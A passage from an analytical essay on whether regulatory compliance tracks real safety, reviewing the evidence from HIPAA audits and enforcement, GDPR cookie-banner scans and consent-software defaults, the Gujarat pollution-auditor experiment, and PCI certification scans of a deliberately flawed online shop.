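Healthcare also has a public record of failures. Hospitals, clinics and insurers must report breaches of patient data to HHS, the US health department, which publishes those affecting 500 or more people. But it has no equivalent of the auditor's opinion on a company's controls. Nobody routinely reads a clinic's risk analysis, so the best evidence on the quality of this paperwork comes from a round of audits by the department's Office for Civil Rights in 2016 and 2017.

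### What the auditors received

HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) explains how the department chose whom to audit. The department sorted healthcare organisations into categories, such as hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and drew at random from each, excluding any it was already investigating. It selected 166 organisations, of which 150 were healthcare providers and most of the rest were health plans. It then asked them for lists of the contractors who handled patient data for them, and picked 41 at random.

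The sample is a much better guide to ordinary practice than interviews with admired privacy officers. More than half of the providers were medical practitioners rather than hospitals or pharmacies. But the office later described participation as voluntary, so some of the worst organisations may have chosen not to take part.

Each organisation had ten working days to upload its documents. The office audited 63 of the 166 on security and the other 103 on patients' rights and breach notices, and it audited all the contractors on security. Auditors rated each item from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). A 2 meant the organisation substantially met the requirement, and a 3 meant it had tried but done an inadequate job. "Risk management" in the table means acting on the risks the analysis identified.

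| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis, providers and plans | 0 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| Risk management, providers and plans | 2 | 2 | 15 | 28 | 16 |
| Risk analysis, contractors | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Risk management, contractors | 0 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 |
| Posting the privacy notice online | 59 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Content of the privacy notice | 2 | 34 | 40 | 11 | 16 |

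None of the 63 audited providers and plans earned the top rating for risk analysis, and 94% fell short on risk management. Most did well at posting a privacy notice prominently on their websites, but only two of 103 had a notice that fully met the rules.

A rating of 4 meant "negligible efforts". HHS gives the example of an organisation whose policies "are copied directly from an association template". Auditors also received policy manuals from outside vendors with no sign that the organisation had reviewed, adapted or implemented them. Some organisations sent irrelevant documents, such as a page about pharmacy fraud.

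Many organisations relied on outside firms to do or manage their risk analysis, but HHS found that these firms "frequently failed to meet the requirements". Others wrongly assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole Security Rule. Providers commonly sent records of a security vendor's work without any analysis explaining why they needed it.

These findings confirm that organisations used template policies and that some did nothing with them. They are weaker evidence that templates make security worse. HHS did not count the copied manuals or compare the organisations that used them with any others. The ratings can't be used for that comparison either, because an auditor who recognised a copied policy could give it a 4 for being copied.

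HHS does not object to templates as such. Its report recommends the department's own model privacy notice "as a template", and many of the failed notices would probably have scored better if the organisations had copied it. A privacy notice mostly lists rights that are the same for every patient in the country, whereas a risk analysis has to describe one organisation's computers, staff and building, which a national association knows nothing about.

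Existing paperwork could also take the place of a fuller risk analysis. Organisations with some evidence of risk management often submitted documents they had prepared for a federal programme that rewards the use of electronic health records. Those documents covered only data in the certified records system, so they would miss something like a spreadsheet of patients on a doctor's laptop. The programme may have led some organisations to do nothing further and others to do their first analysis of any kind.

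### What an audit of documents misses

An auditor who only reads documents can't see whether a drive is encrypted or a door is locked. A clinic with good security but no paperwork would get a 5, the worst rating, and one with an excellent plan and forged logs might get a 1, the best. Of the 56 organisations that replied to their draft results on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request for documents, and had sent too little or nothing. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect incomplete submissions.

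Probably not all of them do. In 2012 the office visited organisations in person and checked what they did as well as what they had written down, and it found problems with risk analysis and risk management then too. The later documents also contained direct evidence of unfinished safety work, such as encryption plans that the organisation had never carried out. One small provider did improve, submitting an inadequate analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a detailed one from 2015.

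HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that the auditors had checked at most 8 of the 180 requirements in their own protocol. Only two of these concerned security, and neither covered physical or technical protections. The Office for Civil Rights had also planned a smaller set of thorough on-site audits but never did them.

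The audits also had few consequences. When the results came out, HHS (2020) quoted the office's director, Roger Severino, promising to continue enforcement until healthcare organisations "get serious about identifying security risks". But the inspector general found that the office had identified more than 70 organisations with serious problems and opened a follow-up review of security at only one of them. It opened two more reviews about privacy and breach notices. It did not require any organisation to fix the problems the auditors had found, or check whether it had.

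The office replied that it lacked the money and staff to pursue every organisation with deficiencies. It also argued that the law lets organisations pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan, and that compulsory corrections might discourage them from taking part in audits. The inspector general answered that organisations that pay a penalty must still comply. The office accepted the other three recommendations, including one to cover physical and technical protections, and the HHS Office of Inspector General now lists all three as implemented. In July 2026, the inspector general closed the recommendation on getting deficiencies corrected, which had not been implemented.

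HHS's *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program* describes a new round of 50 audits on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. OCR has also prepared a 41-question survey of the organisations it audited in 2016 and 2017, covering what they changed afterwards, how much work it took to collect the documents, and how the audit affected their daily operations. The survey comes closer than most official research to addressing what the paperwork displaced, although few people will remember much about a fortnight of document collection seven or eight years earlier.

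### Whether compliance goes with fewer breaches

Breaches measure results more directly than documents do. The inspector general reports that the number of breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022. Attackers also became more active, and nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without HIPAA, so the rise doesn't show that the law has failed. To judge the law's effect, researchers have to compare hospitals with one another.

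In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied the relationship between compliance and breaches using data from 243 hospitals. Compliance can reduce breaches, but a breach can also change how compliant a hospital thinks it is, so they used a model that estimates both effects together. They also separated hospitals with mature security operations from those without.

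Greater compliance significantly improved security in the less mature hospitals but made no difference in the mature ones. This is roughly what we would expect if compliance leads hospitals to take basic precautions that the better-run ones have already taken. In the terms used earlier, *W*₀, the safety work a hospital would have done anyway, was low in the first group and high in the second.

Crowding out should also be easiest to find at mature hospitals, since they have the most safety work to displace. If compliance had displaced a lot of it, their security should have got worse. Kwon and Johnson found no such effect on average, though that could hide harm at some hospitals and benefits at others. They also relied on hospitals' perceptions of their own compliance, which the federal audits suggest may be too generous.

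Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), studied why hospitals kept having breaches even though they kept buying security technology. They suspected decoupling, the gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what its staff do. Their data covers more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They measured investment by counting how many of ten kinds of security tool a hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. The count doesn't measure how much a hospital spent or how well its staff used the tools.

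Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security tools had more breaches, the opposite of what they expected. The order of events doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when they compared one year's tools with the next year's breaches and one year's breaches with the next year's tools. They suggest that publicity about new security may attract hackers. Another possibility is that hospitals with better monitoring notice breaches that others miss.

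To look for decoupling, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts hospitals into two groups according to how their risk of a breach changed over the years. They called these groups "symbolic" and "substantive" adopters of technology. Having more tools was associated with a rising risk among symbolic adopters and with no clear trend among substantive adopters. By 2013, the estimated yearly risk of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Since only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, the symbolic group must have been small, perhaps one hospital in 20.

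This argument is partly circular. The symbolic group had more breaches, but breaches helped to define that group. Nobody observed whether these hospitals used their security tools properly. Suppose two hospitals have the same tools and use them equally well, but one is unlucky and suffers breaches in 2012 and 2013. The model will tend to put the unlucky hospital in the group with rising risk, which the researchers call symbolic.

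As the independent part of the test, Angst and colleagues then checked which kinds of hospital were in each group. They had predicted from theory that seven characteristics would make a hospital more likely to be a symbolic adopter. Six predictions were correct, including those for small, old and for-profit hospitals. The seventh was wrong, as teaching hospitals were less likely to be symbolic adopters. That is a respectable result, but a small, old hospital may have more breaches because it has outdated computers and too few staff, even if everyone there takes security seriously.

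Two other details weaken the finding. First, the researchers counted a breach at a parent company as a breach at every hospital it owned, so the 938 breaches are not 938 separate incidents. A single breach at a hospital chain's head office could therefore look like a pattern across many hospitals. They found 515 hospital breaches from 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson found 234 affected hospitals using the same databases. Second, the effect of extra tools did not differ much between the groups. The estimated trends were 0.06 and 0.02 on the model's scale, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

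The federal programme for electronic health records, whose paperwork the auditors had found incomplete, offers a better comparison. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it met a list of standards, including carrying out or reviewing a security risk analysis. The hospital made this declaration itself, without the outside auditor's opinion that SOX requires. Researchers matched hospitals that attested to the first stage of the standards with similar hospitals that didn't, and compared how the number of breaches changed in the two groups.

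The effects depended on the type of breach and on the timing:

| Type of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

Accidents might have risen at first because staff were struggling with a new records system, or because new checks revealed more mistakes. Researchers who stopped after a year would have concluded that attestation stopped hackers but made staff more careless, while those who looked later, and only at accidents, would have found only the benefit.

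The comparison is evidence that attestation was more than a formality. However, hospitals attested to a package of new technology and procedures, so the risk analysis may have contributed little to the result. Hospitals also chose when to attest, and matching can adjust only for measured differences between them.

### Enforcement since the audits

A penalty for a bad risk analysis usually follows a breach or a complaint. The Office for Civil Rights now groups many of these cases under a "Risk Analysis Initiative". In February 2026, HHS announced the initiative's 11th case, a settlement with Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment centre in Illinois (HHS, 2026). In April, the office settled four ransomware investigations. *Ransomware enforcement update* (LaMaster and Connelly, 2026) reports that these incidents affected more than 427,000 people and that the organisations paid just over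 $1 million in settlements. All four organisations also accepted two years of monitoring.

The 14th case followed in June, when HHS settled with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts for $450,000 (Nixon Peabody, *Health plan settlement marks OCR’s 20th ransomware enforcement action*, 2026). Jaeger reported in August that the hospital group OSF Healthcare had paid $552,250 after a ransomware breach (*OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*, 2026).

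Settlements remain rare and slow. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counted 16 that involved an inadequate risk analysis between January and August 2025, followed by a six-month gap. By comparison, organisations reported 64,592 breaches in 2022, most of them small. Fisher's *Record Access Remains an Issue* (2026) reported in August that settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half. The latest case in Fisher's *Ransomware Fallout* (2026) is an October settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network, more than three and a half years after the attack that led to it.

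In the random audits, 54 of 63 providers and plans had an inadequate risk analysis. Investigators would therefore probably find a bad analysis at a hospital whether or not it had suffered a ransomware attack, so these cases don't prove that bad analyses cause breaches.

If the office asks for the analysis only after something has gone wrong, a clinic has a reason to keep a document that will look good to an investigator. It has as much reason to prevent a breach only if it thinks one is likely. Since 2021, HHS has had to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. Having them can reduce a fine or end an audit early, so an organisation gets some credit for doing the work if it can show that it did.

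The office may also be starting to look beyond the analysis itself. Tech for Senior Living's *Why Is OCR Enforcing HIPAA Again in 2026?* (2026), a blog post, reports that the director, Paula Stannard, has confirmed that investigators will check whether organisations acted on the risks they found. A clinic that wrote "no encryption" in its analysis and then did nothing would fail that check. Such a policy would give clinics more reason to fix the risks they record, but it would also discourage them from looking for risks, as Coglianese and Lazer warned. A generic template makes it easy to record very few.

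### The stalled Security Rule

At the end of the Biden administration, HHS proposed a more direct solution, a revision of the Security Rule. It would require equipment inventories, maps of where patient data goes, encryption, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and a yearly compliance audit. Organisations would have 240 days after publication to comply. Many of these requirements already appear in the correction plans that organisations sign when they settle, according to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026).

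The revision would make some failures much easier to identify. Under the present rule, the owner of Clinic B, the dental practice with an unencrypted backup drive on the front desk, could dispute what counts as reasonable for a small practice. Requiring encryption would leave much less to interpret, and an inspector could check the drive in a few minutes. The inventory and yearly audit requirements would be easier to satisfy with bought documents than the encryption requirement.

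The main objection is cost. Mondaq's *HIPAA Security Rule Still on Track for Finalization* cites the office's own estimate of $9 billion in the first year, and describes a shift from a flexible rule to a rigid one that some organisations could find difficult to follow. Some of that money would go on safety work, such as encryption and better logins, rather than paperwork. But to afford these, a small clinic might have to give up another precaution that suited it better, which is the usual argument against prescribing a technology.

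The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. More than 100 healthcare organisations signed a letter about it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) notes that there is also pressure to modernise the rule, particularly since the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which led to the largest breach of health data in US history.

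HHS had planned to finish revising the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. In July it moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, says agencies use "long term actions" for rules they don't expect to act on within 12 months. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) also lists July 2027 as a projected date.

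The department has continued some work on HIPAA. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in November it finished a separate revision of the Privacy Rule, which should give patients faster access to their records. The 2016 and 2017 audits had found that 89% of organisations fell short on giving patients this access.

Even the stricter Security Rule would leave some important terms open to interpretation. It would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of a current "authoritative source", without naming the standards or the source. In the post *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade body for makers of health-record software, complains that organisations would have to guess what compliance means. Many would probably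 ask a consultant or vendor.

The association wants HHS to name a set of voluntary cybersecurity practices that the department developed with an industry council. Clinics would then know clearly what counts as compliance, but guidance that the industry helped to write would become the legal test. This is much as Edelman's theory predicts, although the association is asking for it openly and the guidance may well be good. The main publications date from 2023, so HHS would have to resume updating them for the rule to keep up with attackers.

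## Automated scans of websites: the evidence on GDPR

A website is easier to check than a clinic, because a program can visit it, click "reject" and record what it does next. Researchers have run such checks on hundreds of thousands of sites since GDPR took effect. They mostly look at cookies, small files that a website, or another company whose code runs on it, stores in a visitor's browser. Many cookies hold an identifier that lets advertising companies recognise the same person across sites. European law requires consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for.

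### How consent software works

Many site owners get their cookie banner from a consent-software company such as OneTrust, Cookiebot or Quantcast. The owner adds the company's code to the site and chooses the banner's wording, its buttons and which advertising companies it covers. When someone visits, the software estimates their location from their IP address and looks for a saved choice. If it finds none, it shows the banner, records the visitor's answer and passes it to the site's advertising tools. Many products encode the answer in a standard text string, which the trade body IAB Europe defined in its Transparency and Consent Framework.

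A bad default can break the law at several points:

- **The buttons.** Regulators expect refusing to be as easy as accepting, so a banner that hides "reject" on a second page fails. So does one with pre-ticked boxes, or one that treats scrolling as consent.
- **The list of companies.** Consent has to be informed, but few people will read a list of several hundred advertisers.
- **The blocking.** The owner often has to label each piece of tracking code by hand. Code without a label runs whatever the visitor chose.
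- **The record.** *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) cites studies in which consent software recorded a yes before the visitor had answered, or after the visitor had withdrawn consent.

Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022), in *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, installed ten consent services from five companies on empty websites to test their default settings. Six made "accept" more prominent than "reject", and a seventh had no "reject" button on its first page. Quantcast's default list contained 751 advertising companies, which website owners could remove only by hand.

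The companies that sold consent banners offered compliance, but some also promised to raise the share of visitors who consent, which is what sites that depend on advertising want. Crownpeak described its banners as "Made for Marketers" and its competitors' as made for compliance. CookiePro, a OneTrust brand, offered a tool for comparing how often visitors consented under two versions of a banner.

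CookiePro's scanner rated an empty website "High Risk" because it had no banner or privacy notice, even though a site without cookies needs no banner. Quantcast's free banner made the site less private, because until March 2021 it placed a tracking cookie before visitors had responded to it. This is unusually direct evidence of a template doing harm, though few sites that install a banner are free of trackers to begin with.

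Toth and colleagues could test only the services they could access. LiveRamp never gave them access, and TrustArc didn't reply within a month. Their results show what happens when a website owner accepts every default, but not how many owners do.

### What the scans found

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a September 2019 scan of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, which collected 680 consent banners from five leading vendors. To pass, a banner had to require a clear action to consent, make rejecting everything take no more clicks than accepting it, and leave all optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the 680 passed. Four of the five vendors had at least one customer that passed, so most of the products could evidently meet the conditions. The scan couldn't show whether the vendors or their customers were to blame for the failures.

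Among the vendors, Quantcast had the highest share of passing banners, at 26.2%. However, its banner later turned out to place a tracking cookie before users had consented, which a check of the buttons alone would not reveal.

Nouwens and colleagues also showed banners to 40 people in the United States as they browsed, and removing "reject all" from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The group was small and mostly young, but later studies by other researchers found increases of 13 to 30 points.

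Banners have improved since then. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 sites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. Their method missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

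The largest recent scan, *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), collected data from 254,148 sites in 31 countries in August and September 2024. Two-thirds of the sites had a banner, and 15% of the banners met the minimum under a stricter test, which required equally visible buttons and some way to choose between purposes. That is slightly better than the 11.8% in the UK five years earlier, but the two figures come from different tests and sets of sites.

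Scans that follow the cookies themselves find worse compliance. *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, 2022) checked almost 30,000 sites and found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of them. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined 97,000 sites and found that 65.4% of those with an option to reject cookies probably collected data from visitors who had chosen it.

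*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) is especially relevant to templates because it covers only sites that used OneTrust's or Cookiebot's software. A program visited popular English-language sites from eight places, rejected everything it could and then browsed further. For visits from Ireland, 96% of the sites had at least one violation. On 90%, the program found cookies the banner didn't list, and on 86% it found cookies it had just rejected.

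In these figures, a site that forgot to list one cookie counts as a violator, just like a site that ignores every refusal. Bollinger and colleagues found ignored refusals on 21.3% of sites, far below the 86% in the later *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations*. The later study visited each site ten times and looked at more of its pages, so it had more chances to catch a stray cookie. It suggests that violations are increasing, but the difference in method could easily explain the small rise in the overall rate. It also accepts that some of its "violations" may be legal, since GDPR allows companies to use data on grounds other than consent.

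Even so, the gap between what cookie banners offer and what websites do looks a lot like decoupling. More banners now have a "reject" button, which anyone can see, but the button often doesn't work, which is harder to detect. In most cases, the cause may be carelessness. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations* attributes violations to website owners who label tracking code wrongly or forget to update their settings, and to vendors' scanners that overlook cookies from things like embedded videos.

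Consent violations extend beyond cookie banners. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) checked 3,598 web forms that ask for consent and found violations on 94.1% of them. A site's own banner also can't fully protect a visitor. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) describes how, after someone accepts a tracking cookie on one site, their browser can send it while they visit another, even if the second site's banner lets them refuse.

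### Ready-made banners against home-made ones

The 2024 data collected by Nouwens and colleagues allows a rough comparison between organisations that used a template and those that didn't. At least 67% of the banners came from an outside vendor. Their published counts imply that at least 16% of these vendor banners met the minimum, compared with at most 14% of the rest. Using a vendor's banner therefore seems to have been slightly better than making one, but the choice of vendor mattered much more. The table shows the five most common vendors, plus Shopify, which includes a banner in its online shop software.

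| Vendor | Share of ready-made banners | Met the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Usercentrics | 17% | 17% |
| CookieYes | 12% | 8% |
| OneTrust | 8% | 41% |
| Osano | 7% | 4% |
| Complianz | 6% | 9% |
| Shopify | 1% | 65% |

Nouwens and colleagues also ran a regression, in which ready-made banners had a bigger advantage, of about 14 percentage points for Usercentrics and 37 for OneTrust. But the regression has as many sites as their full list of targets, which suggests they counted sites with no banner as failures. That would make sites without a vendor look less compliant than they are, since some of the sites with no banner may not need one.

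Dimova and colleagues found a similar spread using a looser test, which banners passed if they had a "reject" option anywhere in them. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners passed, compared with 27% of home-made ones and 13% of those made with a free tool called Cookies Consent.

None of this proves that switching vendors would make a site more compliant, because a company with a careful legal department may both choose an expensive product and set it up properly. But if vendors' defaults cause much of the difference, a regulator could improve thousands of sites by getting one vendor to change its defaults.

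The two teams disagree about whether vendors or regulators have more influence. In the 2024 data, the vendor explained about 18% of the variation in compliance between sites. Official guidance explained less than 1%, and fines had no detectable effect. Dimova and colleagues found that countries with published guidance or more enforcement cases had more compliant banners, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.42. Banners improved at about the same time whether or not they came from a vendor, so the team concluded that site owners made most of the improvements and that vendors barely responded to regulators.

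Both sets of numbers could be right. Averaging by country removes most of the differences between individual sites, so a national factor looks stronger. People in countries with active regulators may also care more about privacy in the first place.

The French case gives better evidence on timing. At the end of 2021 the French regulator penalised Google and Meta for not offering "reject" alongside "accept", and many more French sites had a "reject" button by the following March. No similar rise had followed the regulator's written recommendation or the end of its grace period. This suggests that penalties worked where advice had not, although one member of Dimova's team works for that regulator. Complaints can work too. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb wrote to about 500 sites that used OneTrust, and 42% had fixed the problems by August.

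### Privacy policies from a generator

Software can also write privacy policies. *Is It a Trap?* (Pan et al., 2024) examined ten online generators that produce them for mobile apps. The generated policies did not fully comply with GDPR or with similar laws in California and Brazil. The study also compared the generators' output with more than 46,000 policies from Android apps and estimated that about a fifth of the apps' policies could have come from a generator.

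The study doesn't show that developers would have done better without a generator. Someone who builds an app in their spare time might have copied another app's policy or published none. A generator can supply the standard passages, as the health department's model privacy notice does. But the developer has to know what data the app collects and enter it correctly, and an app often contains other companies' code that its developer has never examined.

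### Whether GDPR reduced tracking

A site can break GDPR and still track people less than it would have without the law. Researchers have tried to estimate the law's effect on tracking in several ways.

One approach is to look for a sudden change when the law took effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after GDPR came into force, the number of these companies used by the websites fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Few other events could explain so abrupt a fall. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely.

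Demirer and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using records from a large cloud-computing provider. They measured how European companies' use of data changed after GDPR and subtracted the change at comparable American companies, which removes trends that affected both. European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. Holding less personal data counts as safety work, because nobody can steal or misuse records that a company doesn't have. However, some companies may have deleted useful, harmless information.

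*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations* compares visitors to the same sites at about the same time. After rejecting cookies, a visitor from Ireland still received about nine third-party cookies (cookies from companies other than the site's owner) per site. A visitor from Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law, received 29. Because the sites were the same, the difference can't be due to European websites being more careful.

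The law may not explain the whole gap, since advertisers may pay more to reach Americans. Consent software may also contribute, because its vendors mostly supply legal templates for the EU and California. A site owner who wants to comply with the law in Canada or Singapore has no ready-made settings. Visitors from those two countries received far more cookies than visitors from Ireland. The EU template may have helped limit cookies for Irish visitors, though stricter European enforcement would produce the same pattern.

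Penalties probably explain websites' behavior better than the wording of the law does. Europe had required consent for tracking cookies since 2009, but a four-year study cited by Nouwens and colleagues found that the share of sites breaking that rule stayed the same. In their 2025 paper, Nouwens and colleagues argue that GDPR changed little about what websites were supposed to do, and that companies rushed to install banners because they feared much larger fines. The temporary fall that Johnson and colleagues found fits this explanation, because regulators issued few of those fines in the first years.

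### Rulings on the shared framework

IAB Europe's framework is an industry-wide template whose rules shape the banners of many competing vendors. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the framework broke GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the string recording a visitor's choices can be personal data, because companies can link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also held that IAB Europe can share responsibility for how its members record those choices, even if it never sees the strings. That responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what advertisers do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but it reached much the same conclusions and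 kept the fine.

The Belgian authority did not accept the framework, although Edelman's theory suggests that regulators will accept a standard that nearly everyone in an industry has adopted. But the framework is still in use, and the fine was tiny compared with those that site owners have faced. Dimova and colleagues counted €645 million in fines imposed by the French regulator alone in cookie cases.

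Regulators usually pursue the site owner rather than the consent-software vendor, since the owner remains responsible for the site even when the fault lies in a vendor's default. Toth and colleagues argue that vendors should probably count as data controllers, the GDPR's term for those who decide how and why to use personal data. *Consent Management Platforms under the GDPR* (2021) examined the same question. If regulators treated vendors as controllers, vendors would have a reason to stop offering settings that break the law.

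### Proposals to replace the banner

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Sites would have to let visitors refuse with a single click and could not ask again for six months. Article 88b would also let people set their preferences once in their browser, which would send those preferences to every site automatically. Dimova and colleagues support such a signal because it would leave vendors less room to design misleading banners. In *Ban Cookie Banners*, Klonick (2025) objects more fundamentally to banners, arguing that they make surveillance seem normal without preventing it.

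A browser signal removes the misleading button, but experience in the United States suggests it won't be enough by itself, because sites still have to act on it. A setting called Global Privacy Control already lets people there send a refusal automatically. *One String to Rule Them All* cites a study in which only 15% of publishers correctly recorded that refusal in the advertising industry's newer consent string.

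Blocking cookies in the browser avoids that problem. Bollinger and colleagues built an extension, CookieBlock, that sorts cookies by purpose and removes the intrusive ones without relying on the website. On 100 randomly chosen sites, it removed roughly 90% of the intrusive cookies and did little damage to how the sites worked. But advertising companies are already moving some of their tracking from the browser to their own servers, where extensions and researchers' scans can't easily detect it.

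## Experiments and matched comparisons: do certificates track safety?

Differences between vendors' banners may reflect differences between their customers, a problem that experiments avoid by assigning treatments at random. Researchers have seldom managed to run such experiments on compliance work, but a team of economists ran one on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

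Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits each plant in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator in a standard format. The plant chooses the audit firm and pays it.

As safeguards, the system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator bar firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

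Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed the auditor's position in four ways:

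- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Checking.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

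Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers took readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from the boiler), and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' cluster had come from plants carefully keeping their emissions just below the limit, the engineers would have found it too.

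Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors volunteering for the new scheme can't explain the change.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure because other samples from those plants were also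 very high.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from about 57% to 60%. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

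The experiment cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, if auditors were paid a higher fee but no measurements were repeated, they could take the extra money and keep making up readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but that comparison is over time and was not randomised.

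The experiment bears on templates because auditors used the same standard report format under both sets of rules, yet fabrication was widespread under one and reporting was fairly honest under the other. But the experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it doesn't show how much the plants would have polluted with no audits. It also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

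Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They call these figures tentative because the calculations rely on rough estimates of pollution damage.

### A shop full of security flaws

Another way to test certifiers is to give them something that ought to fail, as *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) did with the companies that certify online shops.

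Businesses that accept payment cards have to follow a security standard set by a council of the big card brands. Most small online shops show their bank that they comply by filling in a self-assessment questionnaire and passing a remote security scan every three months. Only businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the card brands' council. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and requested another scan.

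All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest required 21 fixes and left seven flaws, including login pages that an attacker could use to send commands to the shop's database. The most lenient required three fixes. None noticed that the shop accepted sensitive information, such as customers' login details, over an unencrypted connection.

Some of these flaws are hard to find from outside, but that doesn't explain all the failures. All six companies noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the open internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, yet only two demanded a fix. Higher prices didn't reliably mean better scans. One company charged $2,995 a year and another $495 for scans that ran on the same system, while a $250 service left slightly fewer flaws than either.

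The scans did cause some safety work, since a shop owner who wanted the certificate would have had to make between three and 21 repairs. But they could also cause pointless work: the strictest company reported a nonexistent flaw in the code that let customers switch currencies, and the researchers had to rewrite that code to pass. If a real shop's programmer did this instead of repairing a login page, it would be a small but clear case of compliance crowding out safety work.

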